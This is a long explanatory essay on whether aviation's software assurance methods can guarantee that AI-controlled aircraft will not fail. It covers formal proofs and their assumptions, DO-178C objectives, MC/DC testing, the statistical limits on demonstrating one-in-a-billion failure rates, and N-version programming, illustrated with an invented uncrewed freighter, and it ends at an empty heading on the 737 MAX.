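# Can aviation's software methods guarantee that AI-controlled systems will not fail?

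## What is being claimed when software is called safe

Flight software runs on an aircraft's own computers. In a fly-by-wire aeroplane, the pilot moves a stick, and a computer reads the movement and calculates how far to move the control surfaces. A mistake in that software can kill everyone aboard, so aviation authorities examine it before they approve the aircraft, and they have had decades to work out how. The first edition of the main software standard, DO-178, appeared in 1981, according to *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, a page from RTCA, the American body that publishes the standard.

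That practice was developed for software that people write. Developers now want to put neural networks in aircraft too, and it is not obvious that the same practice can guarantee that such an aircraft will not fail. The answer depends largely on what "guarantee" means. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets its requirements, and it comes in degrees. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for a stated model under stated assumptions. It does not come in degrees, but it covers only that property and that model under those assumptions. Someone who calls software safe may mean either, and neither is a promise that the software will never fail.

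### Written software, models and learned components

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. Much of the industry now uses model-based development, in which engineers write the design as an executable model, often a diagram of connected blocks, before producing the code. Cofer, Whalen and Miller write that this is attractive because engineers can run the model on a desktop computer and automatically generate code and test cases from it. Translators can also convert the model into a form that proof tools accept.

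Those proof tools belong to formal methods, which establish properties of software, or of a model of it, by mathematical reasoning over all cases. In *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certifiers, the computer scientist John Rushby (1993) explained why covering all cases matters so much for software. Physical structures mostly behave smoothly, so a wing that holds at two speeds will very likely hold at a speed between them. Software moves in discrete steps and branches at each one, so two successful tests give little reason to trust an untested input between them.

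Rushby gives an example of a provable statement about a program that finds whole-number square roots: for any integer *x* with 0 ≤ *x* < 2¹⁶, the program produces an integer *y* such that *y*² ≤ *x* < (*y* + 1)². If *x* is 10, then *y* must be 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. A proof covers every input at once. Testing could also cover all 65,536 inputs of this program, but a program with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second.

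Brown, Delseny and colleagues divide formal methods into three families in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, written while their group was drafting aviation's guidance on the subject. In theorem proving, an engineer builds a mathematical argument with a computer's help. Model checking explores every behaviour of a model. Abstract interpretation uses a picture of the program's data that is deliberately coarse enough to cover every real execution. Brown and colleagues count an analysis as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. A sound tool may still raise false alarms.

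A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Usually it is a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that engineers freeze before use. Certifiers of conventional software expect developers to connect each behaviour to a documented requirement, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. No programmer wrote the decision path in a trained network, so no line of code corresponds to the requirement, and the evidence must also cover the training data and method.

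### Verification and validation

Checking a system consists of verification and validation. Verification establishes that engineers built the system to its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do, while validation establishes that the specification is the right one. Rushby reports that FAA staff describe validation informally as "showing that you got the requirements right". NASA distinguishes the two in much the same way, but places more emphasis on validating the finished product by trying it in its intended environment.

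One of Rushby's examples of an imprecise specification requires the undercarriage to be down for landing but gives no height at which to lower it. A program that lowers the wheels one metre above the runway satisfies that specification. Verification would correctly pass the program, and only validation could catch the problem.

Proof cannot complete validation, because validation involves a comparison with what people need from the aircraft, and nobody has those needs in mathematical form. Proof can still help. Rushby recommends posing "challenges" to a formal specification, which are conjectures that should follow from it if it is right. His example is a specification for sorting a list, where the challenge is to prove that sorting an already sorted list leaves it unchanged. Often the specification does not settle this, because its author never considered the order of equal items. The author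 then has to decide whether that order matters.

Missing requirements cause serious faults. Rushby cites a study by Robyn Lutz of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She found that engineers who checked their requirements against a list of common omissions could have caught more than 75% of the safety-critical faults that came to light only when they put the systems together and tested them. This judgement was made in hindsight about two spacecraft, so the percentage should not be applied to airliners. Still, it suggests that a large share of dangerous faults can begin in the specification, and checking the code against the specification will not find them.

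### The form of a guarantee

Every formal guarantee has the same form: **system S has property P under assumptions A.** *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the inputs to a proof tool in nearly these terms: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. Most of the assumptions are in the model of the environment. The tool returns yes or no, and a "no" normally comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

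Rushby writes the form in logic as

*assumptions* ⊃ (*design* ⊃ *requirements*)

where ⊃ means "implies". This is equivalent to: if the assumptions hold and the real thing matches the design, then it meets the requirements. In logic an implication with a false premise counts as true. If an assumption fails in flight, the theorem therefore remains a perfectly good theorem, and nothing follows from it about the aircraft.

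For the square-root program, S is the program, P is the inequality, and A includes the condition that *x* is an integer from 0 to 65,535. Requiring more in P or assuming less in A strengthens the result but makes the proof harder. Seshia and colleagues describe a usual compromise for the environment: the model includes more behaviours than are really possible, which makes the guarantee conservative. However, they expect this method to produce so many spurious failures in an environment as unpredictable as rush-hour traffic that verification becomes useless in practice.

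### Where "it will not fail" outruns the proof

**P may be too weak.** The square-root inequality puts no limit on time, so a program that takes an hour to answer can still satisfy it. Rushby gives an aviation example in which a design permits braking only when a load sensor registers weight on the wheels. Engineers can prove that the brakes never come on in the air, but if the sensor fails, the crew may land and find that they have no brakes. A requirement that the brakes work on every landing would have exposed this problem, but somebody has to think of it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that formal analysis covers each requirement exhaustively but gives no assurance that engineers have not forgotten one. They therefore propose separate checks that the set of requirements is complete.

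**A may be false in service.** If another part of the system calls the square-root program with 70,000, the proof no longer applies. A more realistic example from Rushby's research is an algorithm that keeps the clocks of several computers in step. The published proof assumed that every clock began with a correction of zero, which was inconvenient for engineers building the system. Because Rushby's team had a machine-checked version, they could delete the assumption and rerun the proofs, and only a few intermediate steps needed repair. An underrated benefit of formal proof is that engineers must list what they are relying on, so they know what to test in the physical world. Seshia and colleagues also propose choosing assumptions that the system can monitor while it operates.

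**S is a model, not the aircraft.** A proof usually concerns a design or the source code that programmers read, while the aircraft runs object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Brown and colleagues ask for evidence that the proved properties still hold after compilation, and they still require testing of the object code. The hardware that runs the object code can also behave differently from any model of it.

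A JetBlue flight in October 2025 illustrates the last point. The aircraft, from the Airbus A320 family, pitched down without a command. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, cites 15 reported injuries and a diversion to Tampa, and traces the event to a malfunction in the computer that controls pitch and roll. After an analysis, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked operators to install software or hardware protection. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources who put the number of affected jets at about 6,000, over half the global fleet.

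None of these accounts concerns a formal proof, so the incident is not evidence for or against proving software correct. It does show the kind of physical event that a proof about source code leaves out. Such a proof ordinarily assumes that a memory cell still holds the value the program last wrote there. Engineers can include corrupted memory in the model and prove that the software tolerates it, but only if they think to include it.

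The proof can also be wrong. When Rushby's team checked the clock algorithm by machine, they found flaws in all but one of the proofs in the original journal article. He suggests reading "proof" in this field as "logical calculation", since people do not expect a calculation to be infallible.

### The main documents

Six documents organise most of the work on civil aircraft. The engineering society SAE International publishes the two that cover whole systems, and RTCA publishes the four that cover software.

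- **ARP4754B** covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) includes both the validation of requirements and the verification of the design that implements them.
- **ARP4761A** covers safety assessment, in which engineers work out what each failure could do. Its full scope is in SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), and it leaves out security threats.
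- **DO-178C** covers software: the objectives developers must meet and the evidence they must produce, which vary with an assurance level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.
- **DO-331** adapts DO-178C for model-based development.
- **DO-333** adapts DO-178C for formal methods.
- **DO-330** covers tool qualification, the evidence that developers can trust a tool whose output nobody checks again.

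The European body EUROCAE issues equivalents of the RTCA documents under its own numbers. ED-12C, for example, is the equivalent of DO-178C. The documents are not law, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the four software documents as one way to comply with the regulations and allows others. An applicant can use DO-331 or DO-333 only together with DO-178C.

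Developers who follow DO-178C start from requirements that system engineers have already allocated to software, which limits what a software approval can establish. The developers check their work thoroughly against those requirements, but if the requirements are wrong, software that meets them will still behave wrongly.

### An invented aeroplane

The sections that follow use one invented example, an uncrewed aeroplane that carries freight between small airports, with a supervisor on the ground. Real projects are similar. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* reports that the company Reliable Robotics demonstrated a remotely piloted Cessna Caravan, a single-engined aeroplane, in a programme that tests autonomous cargo delivery. Reliable Robotics describes an autopilot that works from taxi to landing and a system that avoids other traffic. The example does the same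 job, but its details are invented and do not describe that company's design.

The invented aeroplane has three functions of interest. A conventional **pitch-control law**, whose code engineers generate from a model, moves the elevator to raise or lower the nose. An **avoidance network** takes the position, speed and heading of another aircraft and advises one of five actions: no turn, or a gentle or hard turn to the left or right. A **runway network** takes images from a forward camera and reports where the runway lies. Both networks stay fixed once training ends.

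For the pitch-control law, engineers can write a full specification in numbers. On every cycle, for every permitted input, the elevator command δ must satisfy δ_min ≤ δ ≤ δ_max, and the computer must finish before the next cycle begins. After a change in the commanded pitch, the nose must settle within a stated tolerance in a stated time, and it must never rise far enough to stall the wing. The specification must also cover what happens when an airspeed sensor fails or two sensors disagree. The assumptions would include limits on weight, balance and gusts, and a minimum elevator response speed. The limit on δ concerns only the code, but the stall requirement also concerns how the aeroplane moves, so S has to include a model of the airframe, and the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

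The purpose of the avoidance network is fairly easy to state. The two aircraft must stay at least a fixed minimum distance apart throughout every encounter. Like the stall requirement, this concerns more than one component. Whether it holds depends on errors in the sensors that track the other aircraft, how quickly the freighter turns, and what the other pilot does, and A must put bounds on each. A full specification would also rule out needless turns, since constant swerving is also a hazard, and would cover encounters with two aircraft at once and turns towards high ground. The network itself could also be given narrower requirements, such as never advising a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left. Such a property may be worth proving, but it does not by itself keep the two aircraft apart.

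In cases like this, Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than the exact behaviour of the learned part. They give minimum distance as an example of a property that is easy to state.

The runway network is hard to specify fully. Ideally, the specification would require the network to report edges within a stated error of the true ones for every image that shows a runway, and to report no runway for every other image. The stated conditions would have to cover darkness, low sun, snow, worn paint and a dirty lens, as well as taxiways, which can look much like runways, and a second runway beside the one the aeroplane has permission to land on. But an image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, and nobody has a mathematical definition of which grids show a runway, so the engineers have no complete P to prove for this function.

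## Setting the safety target, and why testing cannot reach it

Before engineers write the pitch-control law or train either network, they assess how much harm each could do by failing. That assessment determines how often each may fail and how carefully the developers must work. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aeroplanes, sets out the usual method.

### From a function to a target

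Engineers list every function the aeroplane must perform. For each one, they ask what happens if it stops or does the wrong thing. The answers depend on the phase of flight and the weather, so one function usually has several failure conditions. Engineers then classify each condition by its effect on the aeroplane, the people in it and anyone else.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
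|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

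The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. Several failures count as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

The target of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour applies to each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. If a typical large aircraft has 100 such conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The 100 is a round assumption, so the result is approximate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at 10⁻⁹, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (this implies roughly 3,300 flight hours per aircraft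 per year). They consider this requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

The invented freighter has nobody aboard, but it can still kill people on the ground or in other aircraft. A regulator might accept a less strict target for an aeroplane of its size. Using the large-aeroplane figures, the targets for its three functions might be as follows.

The safety target is easiest to set for the pitch-control law. If the law pushes the nose down near the ground, the aeroplane crashes. The FAA normally treats any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, so the target is 10⁻⁹ and the software is level A. Running the same code on three computers protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the code, which all three would share.

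The avoidance network has at least two failure conditions. If it stops and warns the supervisor, air traffic control can probably keep the aircraft apart, which suggests a classification of "major". If it advises a turn towards the other aircraft, the two may collide, which is catastrophic. The worse condition determines the level, so this function is also level A.

If the runway network fails to detect the runway, the aeroplane can climb away and try again, which is perhaps a minor failure. If it reports a taxiway as the runway, the aeroplane may land on an occupied airliner, so the function is level A again unless an independent source of position can catch the error in time.

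A real assessment could differ from this one, mostly over how much the supervisor can do. Applicants who rely on human action have to verify that the warning appears, that the person will recognise it, and that there is time to respond. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors, so the calculation cannot simply include a number for the chance that the supervisor will notice. Engineers then use ARP4754B to pass the levels down from functions to individual pieces of software and hardware. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, published in June 2026, gives additional advice on applying that document.

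### Why software has a level and no failure rate

For hardware, engineers can work towards the target by multiplying failure probabilities. If two power supplies each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers get the individual rates from records of how components wear out.

Software does not wear out, and engineers have no comparable table of rates for mistakes in it, so they leave it out of the multiplication. Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil transport aeroplanes excludes software faults. Software gets only an assurance level. Level A means that the developers did the work DO-178C demands at that level, not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

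The FAA's reason for this is that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively but not a complex one. For complex systems, it lets applicants use "development assurance" instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data, such as the rate at which a team finds defects, because the methods examined did not give results "in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, though it says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

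In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) repeat their unkind paraphrase of aviation's position: authorities require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove that a product achieves it, and so the authorities accept some other, insufficient method. They concede that some people called this a caricature. The paraphrase is right on at least one point, because nobody has demonstrated a connection between the required probability and the accepted method.

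### How much testing one in a billion would take

It may seem odd to speak of a failure rate for software at all, since a program gives either the right or the wrong answer to a given input. But inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, and a faulty program fails whenever one of the bad ones turns up. If bad inputs turn up at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failure in T hours is

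*P*(no failures) = *e*^(−λT)

Suppose that a test of T hours produces no failures. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the probability to 5%:

*e*^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

A test of T hours without a failure can show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/T, because any higher rate would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T must be about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years on one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. If the test produces one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/T, and if engineers then repair the software, they are strictly speaking testing a new program.

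A more realistic programme might run ten test rigs continuously for a year, or 87,600 hours in total. With no failures, that supports a failure rate below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is not quite low enough even for a major failure condition and about 34,000 times too high for a catastrophic one.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They worked out how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was over a million years with one copy being tested, and 114 years with 10,000 copies being tested at once.

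Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use a program's record of failures and repairs to predict how reliable it has become. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. They then extended the trend for six such programs down to the failure rate that flight control would require, and calculated how long testers would need to find the last fault that had to be removed. The time ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued that far.

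This is because frequent faults appear first. After a long period of repair, the remaining faults each cause trouble very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Removing one of those faults takes a long time and barely improves the program.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to put the question in Bayesian terms, which means starting with a degree of belief and updating it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees *t*₀ hours without failure, should give the program this chance of surviving a further *t* hours:

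*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion without failure. This result rests on different assumptions from the 3/T rule, but it is about as discouraging.

Functions that act rarely and run quickly in simulation are an exception. Suppose the freighter comes dangerously close to another aircraft once in 1,000 flight hours. The avoidance network could then meet the 10⁻⁹ target if it gave fatal advice in no more than one in a million such encounters. About 3 million simulated encounters without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence, and a computer can run that many. Butler and Finelli acknowledge the exception for slow systems, but the pitch-control law cannot benefit from it because a flight-control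 program takes in ten or more inputs a second.

Even for the avoidance network, the calculation assumes that the simulator presents each kind of encounter as often as real pilots produce it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible since 1993, and that the doubts have shifted to whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the part that decides whether each answer was right. They also object when readers attribute to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can afford.

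### Writing the program several times

If a single program cannot be shown to be reliable enough, a combination of three less reliable ones might be. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and testers could plausibly check the failure rate of each version individually.

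Butler and Finelli calculate that, without the assumption of independence, the same system's failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson had already used an earlier study to help remove ambiguities from the specification. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared every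 answer with that of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

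One of the shared mistakes involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Viewed from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction, at an angle of 0°, or in opposite directions, at an angle of 180°. More than one student forgot the second case. The specification was clear enough, but the second case is easy to miss. Littlewood and Strigini explain more generally that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000.

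One fair objection is that the programs were short and written by students, and Knight and Leveson admit that the result may not extend to other applications. They also say that it does not make N-version programming useless. The Airbus A310 already used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. But the experiment did rule out multiplying the programs' failure rates together without evidence that they fail independently.

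Coding agents have recently made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents based on 23 different models write the same program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance test. Over a million cases, there were 429 shared failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, and groups of three on 131. Most groups of three never failed, but by the same reasoning as the 3/T rule, a million cases without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below about three in a million per case. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame.

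So diversity improves reliability, but nobody can say in advance by how much. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence of some gain over a single version but no agreement about its size. Measuring the gain for a particular system would again take too much testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and an engineer who then assumed that the versions failed independently would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

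### Starting from confidence that the software has no faults

The best reply to all this comes from a group of researchers that includes Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Littlewood, Strigini and Rushby. They point out that careful development does not produce evidence about a failure *rate*. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so what they support is some probability that no faults are left. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, builds on this. Let *p* be the probability that the software is fault-free, and let *q* be the probability that it fails in a given hour if it is faulty. Fault-free software never fails, so the overall probability of failure in an hour is *q*(1 − *p*), and the probability of surviving *n* hours is

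*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

This probability never drops below *p*, however large *n* becomes. For the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ gave about a 90% chance of 30 years without a failure. Someone who is 90% confident that the software is fault-free can claim the same chance without estimating any failure rate.

The argument is weakest in early service, when the other 10% might include a program that fails in its first week. Failure-free operation makes this less likely, because a program with a large *q* would probably have failed already. Nobody knows *q*, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the lowest chance of future operation without failure. If *p* = 0.9 and the program has run for *r* hours without failure, its chance of running another *r* hours without failure is at least 97%, whereas the observer with no prior opinion could claim only 50%.

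This is a real improvement, but it still requires a very strong starting belief. In the same worst case, the probability of failure in the next hour could be as high as about 0.04/*r*. Getting that below 10⁻⁹ with *p* = 0.9 takes about 39 million hours without failure. With *p* = 0.9999, it takes about 37,000 hours, which a developer could manage. The result now depends mostly on the value of *p*, which somebody has to justify. That is hard to do from a record of past projects. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed on *n* projects out of *n*. The assessor should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99.99% takes nearly 10,000, and the assessor must also know that every one of them really was a success.

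Researchers also disagree about how much evidence each failure-free hour provides. The simplest calculations treat runs as independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) still models failures this way while finding the worst case over many possible starting beliefs. But a flight computer's inputs closely resemble its inputs a tenth of a second earlier. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such dependence and finds that, for some cautious starting beliefs, confidence that the failure probability is below a given bound eventually *falls* as failure-free runs accumulate. One possible explanation is that a long clean record might come from a program whose failures occur in rare clusters, none of which has occurred yet.

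Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider assigning probabilities to design faults infeasible and a temptation to self-delusion, while others cite the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ as a reason to leave the standards alone. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

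Data could settle part of this argument. Rushby proposed an experiment to check whether the theory's predictions hold. Littlewood and Strigini wanted the industry to record how often its recommended practices work, including how often a supposedly proved property later turned out to be false. Nobody was collecting that figure when they wrote in 2011.

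## Following the software standard, and what its record shows

Testing can't show that the freighter's pitch-control law fails no more than once in a billion hours, so its approval has to depend on how the developers wrote and checked it. DO-178C sets objectives for that work, and the number of objectives depends on the software's assurance level. The standard also describes activities for meeting them, but developers may propose others.

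| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Each condition in a decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No requirement |

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives slightly different totals (66, 65, 57 and 28) because they are for the previous edition, DO-178B. The biggest step is from level D to level C. At level D, developers mainly show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. From level C upwards, they must also check the detailed design and the source code.

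### From plans to tested code

Developers start with five plans, which cover development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and the approach to certification. They then write the high-level requirements.

Suppose the freighter's wing must not stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The freighter has two sensors that measure this angle. The developers turn the system requirement into a software requirement that the pitch-control law must push the nose down if both sensors read above a stated limit, or if the supervisor orders a recovery. Low-level requirements add details, such as the limit itself and how fast the elevator should move, so that a programmer can write the code without further information.

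Some requirements appear only during design. For example, the designers might decide to ignore any sensor reading that jumps for less than a tenth of a second, because electrical noise causes such jumps. This rule is a "derived requirement" because it does not come from the system requirements. The designers have to report it to the engineers who run the safety assessment, since ignoring a sensor even briefly could be dangerous.

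Reviewers compare high-level requirements with the system requirements they came from, low-level requirements with the high-level ones, and source code with the low-level requirements. They also check that the requirements are accurate and consistent. NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C in *Explicate '78*. They point out that the standard never defines "accurate", so its users need an agreed definition from somewhere else.

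Testers then write tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm the programmer's mistakes. The tests include both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a sensor value outside its possible range. The developers must also show that the program works on the flight computer, because some errors appear only there. DO-333 lets developers replace some tests with proofs.

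*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes level A traceability as a chain from system requirements through both kinds of software requirement to source code. An assessor can follow the chain forward to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backward to find code that doesn't trace back to any requirement. Such code counts as a defect in the certification evidence even if it works perfectly.

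Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. Holloway and Graydon's list for level B includes independent checks of the requirements, the algorithms, the source code, and how much of the code the tests exercised. The FAA cannot oversee all this itself. According to Rushby, it delegates much of the oversight to engineers it approves but who work for the developers. He concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, but an engineer inside the company may know the system much better than a visitor would.

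### Four tests out of eight

Software can pass every test even if the tests never run half of its code, so developers measure structural coverage, which is which parts of the code the tests ran. At level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

In the stall requirement, let A mean that the left sensor reads high, B that the right sensor reads high, and C that the supervisor has ordered a recovery. The software should push the nose down if

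(A and B) or C

Three conditions, each true or false, give eight combinations. Level B needs only two tests here, one in which the whole expression is true and one in which it is false. MC/DC needs a pair of tests for each condition, in which that condition changes, the others stay the same, and the result changes too. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Push the nose down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
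| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

These tests are good at exposing a wrong operator or a forgotten condition. Suppose the programmer types "or" instead of "and", so that one high reading is enough. A tester working at level B could choose test 1 and a test with all three conditions false, and the faulty program would pass both. Test 2 catches the error because the faulty program puts the nose down when only the right sensor reads high. Test 3 catches a program that ignores condition B.

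A faulty program can pass every test with full coverage. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", the program gives the required answer in all four tests, and those tests achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Yet the program does nothing when the supervisor orders a recovery and the left sensor reads normal. Replacing test 4 with one in which A is false and B and C are true would have exposed the mistake, and the new set achieves full MC/DC on the correct code just as the original does.

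Rushby argues that MC/DC does more than make the testing thorough. The tests come from the requirements, but the developers measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The measurement also reveals code that no test can reach. Such code is a risk because it may turn out to be reachable after all, in a situation the requirements did not foresee. (MC/DC says little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its numbers and hardly at all on decisions in its code.)

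A coverage figure cannot reveal a condition missing from the requirement. If the engineers had asked for a push whenever the left sensor alone reads high, the expression would be "A or C". The program would pass all three tests needed for full coverage, but one bad sensor could still put the aeroplane into a dive.

### The claim that certified software has never caused a crash

The usual argument for this process is its safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error". He was referring to airlines and airspace that meet North American and Western European standards, and he acknowledged several lesser accidents and incidents. Levy and Perl (2026) repeat the claim in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for regulating AI. They write that "to date" there are no recorded crashes due to a failure in software certified under DO-178, but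 for this they cite only Rushby's paper, which predates both 737 MAX accidents.

Software has also prevented many deaths. Rushby says that half of all aviation fatalities used to occur when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that depend on software have largely ended those accidents.

But the claim leaves out events that fell short of a crash. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made manoeuvres that nobody had commanded, after its software accepted data from a failed accelerometer. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* reports that the FAA attributed this to a software error, and that the testing had not covered all possible input conditions.

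What the record shows also depends on what counts as a software error. Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements, and none from programming mistakes. If so, DO-178 works very well at turning requirements into code, and most of the danger is in the requirements themselves.

Rushby also tried to quantify what the record implies. As in his argument about fault-free software, he multiplies the chance that a program is faulty by the chance that it fails if it is, but here he also counts mistaken requirements as faults. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is faulty, which sets the first factor to 1, and test extensively to keep the second below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation in effect assumes that faulty software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, and relies entirely on the first. Meeting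 the 10⁻⁹ target would then require the chance that the program is faulty to be about 10⁻⁹.

Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. The programs involved in the known incidents had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so he puts the failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft makers also test complete systems so extensively that this alone might keep the second factor below 10⁻³. That leaves only about 10⁻⁴ for the first factor, or one faulty program in 10,000. These are rough guesses, and 10⁻⁴ may be too optimistic, because several programs have already failed. For several to be only one in 10,000, tens of thousands of comparable programs would have to be in service.

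### What failed on the 737 MAX

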